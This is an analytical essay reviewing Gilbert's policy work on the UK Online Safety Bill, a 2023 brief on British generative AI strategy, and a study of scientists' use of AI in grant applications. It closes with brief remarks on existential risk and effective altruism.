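The Online Safety Bill was an attempt at the harm-focused regulation that Gilbert favoured. He assessed it in *The Online Safety Bill* (October 2022) with Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge and Edinburgh. They note that data protection law doesn't seem to have reduced online harms. Some of these harms come from deliberate abuse of a platform, as in Myanmar, while others are side effects, for which they cite the suicide of 14-year-old Molly Russell, who had seen graphic images of self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest.

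The bill gave large platforms "duties of care" towards their users, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Anderson and Gilbert support this, though they acknowledge that companies afraid of fines will remove lawful posts and that some users will use the reporting tools to harass opponents. They accept these harms because they follow the political philosopher Judith Shklar, who held that avoiding cruelty should come before promoting social goods. But Shklar was mainly worried about cruelty by governments, so her ideas support their argument about private messages much better than they support a law that makes companies restrict speech under threat of state penalties.

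The bill would have let the regulator, Ofcom, require services such as WhatsApp to scan private messages for child abuse material. These services use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message, and the scanning would have to happen on people's phones. Anderson and Gilbert object that this amounts to mass surveillance without suspicion and would overwhelm the police. The European Commission, which had proposed something similar, had privately accepted a false alarm rate of perhaps 10 per cent. People in the EU send about 10 billion texts a day, so Anderson and Gilbert calculate that this rate would produce a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for every police officer in Europe.

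This calculation is too harsh, because the Commission seems to have meant that one alert in ten would be wrong, while Anderson and Gilbert apply the 10 per cent to every message sent. But the objection still holds for a much more accurate scanner. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, there would be 10 million false alarms a day, about six per officer. Police forces might manage the 100,000 a day produced by an error rate of one in 100,000, but that rate would be very hard to achieve for software that must distinguish grooming from teenagers flirting.

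Anderson and Gilbert propose instead making it easy for users to report abuse, which they call the only known effective way to detect grooming and new abuse images. Reporting works when a victim recognises what is happening and wants help, but it can't detect offenders who send each other pictures, and a child who trusts an abuser may not report him. They would leave much of this work to local police, teachers and social workers. They also argue that a record of violence against women is a better warning sign of terrorism than what someone downloads.

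They made five recommendations:

- Bring gaming platforms within the bill.
- Drop the power to require scanning.
- Spend more on local policing and social work, with a focus on family violence.
- Make companies give users a quick way to block harassers, get illegal material removed and preserve evidence.
- Protect teachers from prosecution over indecent images, so that they can deal with less serious cases among pupils.

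The bill became law as the Online Safety Act in October 2023, after ministers removed the duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults. The Act covers gaming platforms with user chat, such as Roblox, and requires services to offer ways to report content and complain. It also kept the power to require scanning. Ministers told Parliament that Ofcom would use this power only once the technology was feasible, and Ofcom had not used it by the end of 2025.

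Anderson and Gilbert wanted to limit the duties to large companies, because compliance costs could ruin small ones and strengthen big tech. At the time, Ofcom was expected to regulate 30 to 40 providers. The Act's basic duties now apply to more than 100,000 services of every size. Several small forums, including one for hamster owners, closed when the duties took effect in March 2025. The prediction about lawful speech also came true. After age checks began that July, BBC Verify found that X and Reddit were hiding some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from users who hadn't proved their age.

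It is less clear that the duties have reduced cruelty. Anderson and Gilbert hoped they would work like the 2006 rule that British financial firms must treat customers fairly, which they credit with improving the firms' culture. The financial regulator evidently thought this rule was too weak, because it introduced a stricter Consumer Duty in 2023. Ofcom at first mostly fined pornography sites and fringe forums rather than the platforms the brief was about. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million that December. 4chan refused to pay and sued Ofcom in an American court. A more important test began in January 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children.

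## Generative AI, existential risk and effective altruism

In October 2023, Gilbert wrote about generative AI, the technology behind Grok, in a paper with Ann Kristin Glenster, a lawyer at Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy. *Generative AI* (Glenster and Gilbert, 2023) advised British policymakers on how the country could benefit from the technology. Policymakers were then discussing how Britain could become a world leader in foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which others build more specialised products. Glenster and Gilbert thought this goal was unrealistic. They wanted Britain to lead in using the models instead, and wanted an AI Bill so that people would trust the results.

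### Who makes money from generative AI

The best-known foundation models are large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-4. LLMs generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from patterns in their training text. They don't retrieve facts from a database, which is why the LLMs of 2023 often produced false statements.

Glenster and Gilbert divide the industry into layers. Chip designers like Nvidia and cloud companies like Amazon supply computing power. Developers like OpenAI use it to train and run their models. Application companies build products on those models and pay a small fee for each request. Harvey, for example, used OpenAI's models to help lawyers research cases and draft contracts.

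The developers were losing money in 2023. Analysts thought ChatGPT cost $40 million a month to run, or $480 million a year, while OpenAI projected revenue of $200 million for 2023. Investors and big tech companies were paying the difference. Glenster and Gilbert expected the sellers of computing power to gain most in the meantime. They thought application companies were safer than developers, because their costs rose and fell with use and they could easily switch to another model.

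### Why Britain should not build its own models

Britain had little of the computing capacity needed to train generative AI models. An Nvidia chip cost $10,000, and a developer needed thousands of them. According to Glenster and Gilbert, none of the three big cloud companies had a cluster of these chips in Britain, and a £900 million state supercomputer would not be ready until 2026. Stability AI, the best-known British developer, trained its models in the United States. Training abroad would not suit an organisation like the NHS, which can't readily send sensitive data out of the country.

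Britain also had less venture capital, with $31 billion invested in 2022 against $235 billion in the United States. The gap per person is much smaller, at about $460 against $705, but the totals matter more because training a model costs as much in a small country as in a large one. British start-ups usually raise about £1 million to build a first product and more once they have customers, but building a foundation model takes far more money before there are any customers.

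Britain had the necessary skills. Google DeepMind, based in London, was already working on Gemini, now one of the strongest models in the world. But Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and could pay for the computing. The French start-up Mistral is a partial counterexample. It raised €105 million within weeks of its founding in 2023 and was worth €11.7 billion by September 2025, though its models have not caught up with the leaders.

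Glenster and Gilbert also doubted that leadership would be worth having. Most developers had trained their models on the same public data, so none was likely to stay ahead for long, and competition might turn the models into cheap commodities. Meta had just released Llama 2, an LLM that businesses could use instead of paying to develop their own.

Elsewhere in the brief, however, they expect a few dominant developers to emerge and raise their prices. This matters for their strategy because British application companies would do well if models became cheap and interchangeable, but dominant developers could charge them more or compete with them directly. OpenAI already had its own application, ChatGPT.

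### Where the productivity would come from

Glenster and Gilbert think generative AI is about as important as the web. The comparison doesn't imply large economic gains, because they also note that the digital innovations of the previous 15 years had no discernible effect on Britain's measured productivity. Most of the start-ups building applications were making chatbots, writing tools and features for video games, and Glenster and Gilbert don't expect these to transform the economy. They think a transformation is more likely to come from changes in how ordinary firms produce things, comparable to the assembly line in the 1910s or just-in-time production in the 1980s.

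Their best example is software. Ankur Shah, a London entrepreneur who trained as a barrister, told them that he could now build in an afternoon features that used to take months and cost tens of thousands of pounds. He admired Meoweler, a travel site for cats that covers thousands of cities. A designer with no formal training in software had made it for $140, using AI to write the text and draw the pictures. Meoweler shows how cheap it had become to build a website, but sites like it won't add much to national output.

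Their evidence on what people did with ChatGPT is weaker. They say people mainly used it for job applications and homework, which have little economic relevance, and cite a post by Gilbert about Google searches. But Gilbert reported in the same post that about as many searches related to code as to homework, and code is their best example of a productive use. Google searches also wouldn't show use by companies that had built a model into their own software.

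Glenster and Gilbert make a better argument about how know-how spreads. Only a minority of firms use existing digital tools in ways that raise productivity, and generative AI could widen the gap between them and the rest. Many employers had banned it for fear of leaks. Some remote workers used it secretly and kept the time they saved, while some marketing agencies used it to write copy and charged clients the same fees. They therefore wanted incentives for skilled users to share their methods.

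Gilbert had a commercial interest in this advice, because he was selling the kind of know-how he wanted the government to help spread. The brief discloses that he was involved in Shah's project to review insurance products, but not that the two were also selling *Generative AI: An Executive Guide* for $249. According to Product Hunt's *Generative AI* (2023), the guide launched on 11 October, the same month as the brief. The economic argument doesn't depend on Gilbert's motives.

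### The case for an AI Bill

In March 2023 the government had set out five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It left existing regulators to apply them in their own industries. Glenster and Gilbert saw some merit in this and thought it more practical than the EU's single comprehensive law. But they called the principles "so vague as to be nearly vacuous". Nobody was legally required to follow them, so a company that paid to test its product for bias would bear a cost that a less careful rival avoided.

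More than ten regulators dealt with digital technology, so their rules might conflict, and many could act only within limits that Parliament had set. Legislation could also settle who is responsible when several companies are involved. For example, if a British bank buys a lending tool built on an American model, the law could specify whether the bank, the toolmaker or the model's developer must test the tool for bias.

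Glenster and Gilbert made these main recommendations:

- Lobby the big cloud companies to put clusters of AI chips in Britain.
- Increase subsidies for expensive or strategically important work, such as chips and cybersecurity.
- Expand tax relief for investors in early-stage application companies.
- Give tax credits to any business that applies generative AI to its operations or develops products with it.
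- Offer prizes for effective uses that staff discover in industries with low productivity.
- Teach people at school, at university and at work to use generative AI and think critically about it.
- Pass legislation that puts an ethical framework into law across several sectors and forbids high-risk uses.
- Adopt voluntary standards in the meantime, such as one on transparency from the engineering body IEEE.
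- Give regulators more resources, and have a central AI office coordinate them and make sure they enforce the rules.

The advice leaves ministers with a major choice between two approaches. An "AI nationalist" government would favour British suppliers and challenge foreign takeovers, while an open one would use visas and tax breaks to attract foreign founders. Each approach rules out parts of the other, so the advice is less definite than the list suggests.

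The proposed ban also goes further than they seem to have intended. They say the law should forbid high-risk uses that threaten safety in areas such as critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act, which they describe as stringent, allows high-risk uses under strict conditions and bans only uses in a separate category of unacceptable risk. Read literally, their proposal is stricter than the Act, although they warn elsewhere that overly restrictive rules would hold the technology back.

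### What happened next

Britain has gained a lot of computing capacity since 2023. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, opened fully in July 2025. That September, Microsoft promised to invest $30 billion in Britain over four years and to work with the British company Nscale to build a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. This is the kind of investment Glenster and Gilbert wanted the government to lobby for. Ministers cancelled a large planned supercomputer in Edinburgh in August 2024, then revived the project in June 2025 with £750 million. Britain is still far behind the United States, where Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 AI chips at one site in 2025.

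The AI Bill made less progress. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Labour's promise differed from Glenster and Gilbert's proposal, which was mainly about how organisations use AI. Parliament has dealt with some harms separately, for example by making it a crime in 2025 to create fake intimate images of adults without their consent.

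British businesses adopted AI without waiting for a law. According to the Office for National Statistics, the share of firms using some form of it rose from 9 per cent in September 2023 to 23 per cent two years later. More might have adopted it under clear rules, but the figures weaken the argument that Britain needed a bill to get people to use AI. The better argument for legislation is that companies have too little reason to behave responsibly, which doesn't depend on how many firms use AI.

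Both of the brief's forecasts about foundation models were partly right. Models of any given quality became very cheap, but the leading developers' revenue grew rapidly. OpenAI, which had projected revenue of $200 million for 2023, was taking in billions of dollars a year by 2025. The best freely available models are some months behind the leading ones, and many customers evidently pay for the newest.

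Developers still spend heavily on computing, so their revenue does not show that they are profitable. Nvidia's success is much clearer, with profits of tens of billions of dollars a quarter. Glenster and Gilbert were right that sellers of computing power would do well, but they expected this to be temporary, and it has lasted three years.

The British companies they discussed have had mixed fortunes, which mostly support their advice. Stability AI's founder resigned in March 2024, and the Japanese company SoftBank bought the chip designer Graphcore that July. Synthesia, which makes training videos with digital presenters, was worth about $1 billion when they wrote and $4 billion by January 2026. It sells an application, but runs it on its own models.

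### Open models and powerful companies

Gilbert discussed the brief in *How do we regulate to ensure the development of AI* (2023), an interview with ai@cam, Cambridge's AI programme. He said that generative AI brings safety risks, particularly when the software is open-source and anyone can modify it, and that policymakers who want more competition often champion such software. According to the brief's appendix, open models make it harder for a few companies to dominate, but people who run a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. Some had already used Stability AI's open image model to make child sexual abuse material.

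Gilbert did not say which consideration should take priority. His proposals make the choice harder, because a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines needs a model it can run there. Keeping models closed doesn't guarantee safety, because people made the sexualised images with Grok while its developer controlled the service. Ofcom did have a company to investigate, though.

Gilbert also said that much of the responsibility for ethical AI lies with the companies that develop it. He argued that large tech companies have become such powerful political actors that society must decide how to hold them to account if they use their power irresponsibly. He wanted both strong regulation and a culture of responsibility inside the companies, and noted that some, like OpenAI, were calling for stricter rules themselves. This was generous to OpenAI, since Time magazine had reported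 in June 2023 that the company lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI Act. In his work on crypto, Gilbert had been quicker to ask what the companies lobbying governments stood to gain.

### How scientists want to use AI

Gilbert's later work on generative AI is about science. In *Generative AI in Grant Applications*, Wooding and Gilbert (2025) asked what rules a research funder should set for applicants. Steven Wooding is a University of Cambridge researcher who studies how research works. The Danish Villum Foundation published the paper, and the scientists who took part held grants from its programme for unconventional ideas.

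Wooding and Gilbert sent a survey to 101 scientists, and 88 replied. Thirty had used generative AI when preparing a grant application, 21 of them for help with phrasing and 11 to check grammar. Almost 100 scientists then attended a workshop in October 2024. Each wrote four benefits and four drawbacks of using AI in applications, and each table grouped these into themes. The scientists valued AI for improving their writing, summarising literature and testing ideas. They worried most about invented facts and faulty reasoning, and they disagreed about whether AI saved time once they had checked its output.

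The scientists at each table then drafted policies and asked LLMs to revise and criticise them. The sample instructions called for succinct revisions, but the revised versions were always longer. Finally, each scientist got three green stars to support other tables' proposals and one red star to oppose one. A rule making applicants fully responsible for their applications got 20 green stars. A proposal to ban applicants from using AI for a first draft got 11 red stars and no green ones.

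Wooding and Gilbert used the results to write a model policy. It lets applicants use AI to edit, brainstorm and explore literature they have already found. They must check everything and disclose which tools they used and for what, preferably by ticking boxes on the form.

The voting was a rough measure of opinion. With three green stars for every red one, most proposals were likely to look popular, which makes the opposition to a ban on AI drafts more striking. The scientists already held grants, so they may have been more relaxed about the rules than people still competing for their first grant. The policy also relies on honesty, and applicants who fear that reviewers will mark down AI-assisted work have a reason not to tick the box. Participants at one table proposed promising that AI use would not affect the evaluation, but Wooding and Gilbert left this out of the model policy.

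In their 2023 brief, Glenster and Gilbert repeated a claim by GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool, that developers could write code up to 55 per cent faster with AI. Wooding and Gilbert were more careful about productivity. They call such claims self-serving and prefer an academic estimate of 26 per cent.

Participants at one workshop table asked where "the originality line" falls when an AI contributes ideas. The paper records scientists' views on this but doesn't measure whether AI makes them more or less original. The Bennett Institute also lists "Generative AI and Scientific Creativity", a 2026 report by Gilbert and Wooding for the same foundation.

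### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Some researchers think AI could pose one if it became far more intelligent than people. Glenster and Gilbert acknowledge this debate but decline to enter it, "not least because" the government's Frontier AI Taskforce was already working on AI safety. They later add that they don't deny AI safety's importance, but consider only risks that could stop Britain from using generative AI productively. In 2025, Wooding and Gilbert mentioned existential risk once, as a longstanding public fear, and didn't assess it.

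A brief about productivity could reasonably leave the subject out, but the Taskforce could not fill the gap in the law that Glenster and Gilbert had identified. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests models for dangerous capabilities, but it had no legal power to stop a company from releasing one.

Two related ideas, effective altruism and longtermism, have shaped much of the discussion of existential risk. Effective altruism is both a project and a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Michael Nielsen quotes a similar definition in his notes on the movement (Nielsen, 2022). Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher William MacAskill bases it on three premises: future people count, there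 could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better (Plant, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*). Reducing the risk of extinction is therefore one of his priorities.

The Bennett Institute lists no essay by Gilbert on effective altruism or longtermism among his key publications, and web searches found none elsewhere. His utilitarian argument about advertising doesn't reveal his view of either.
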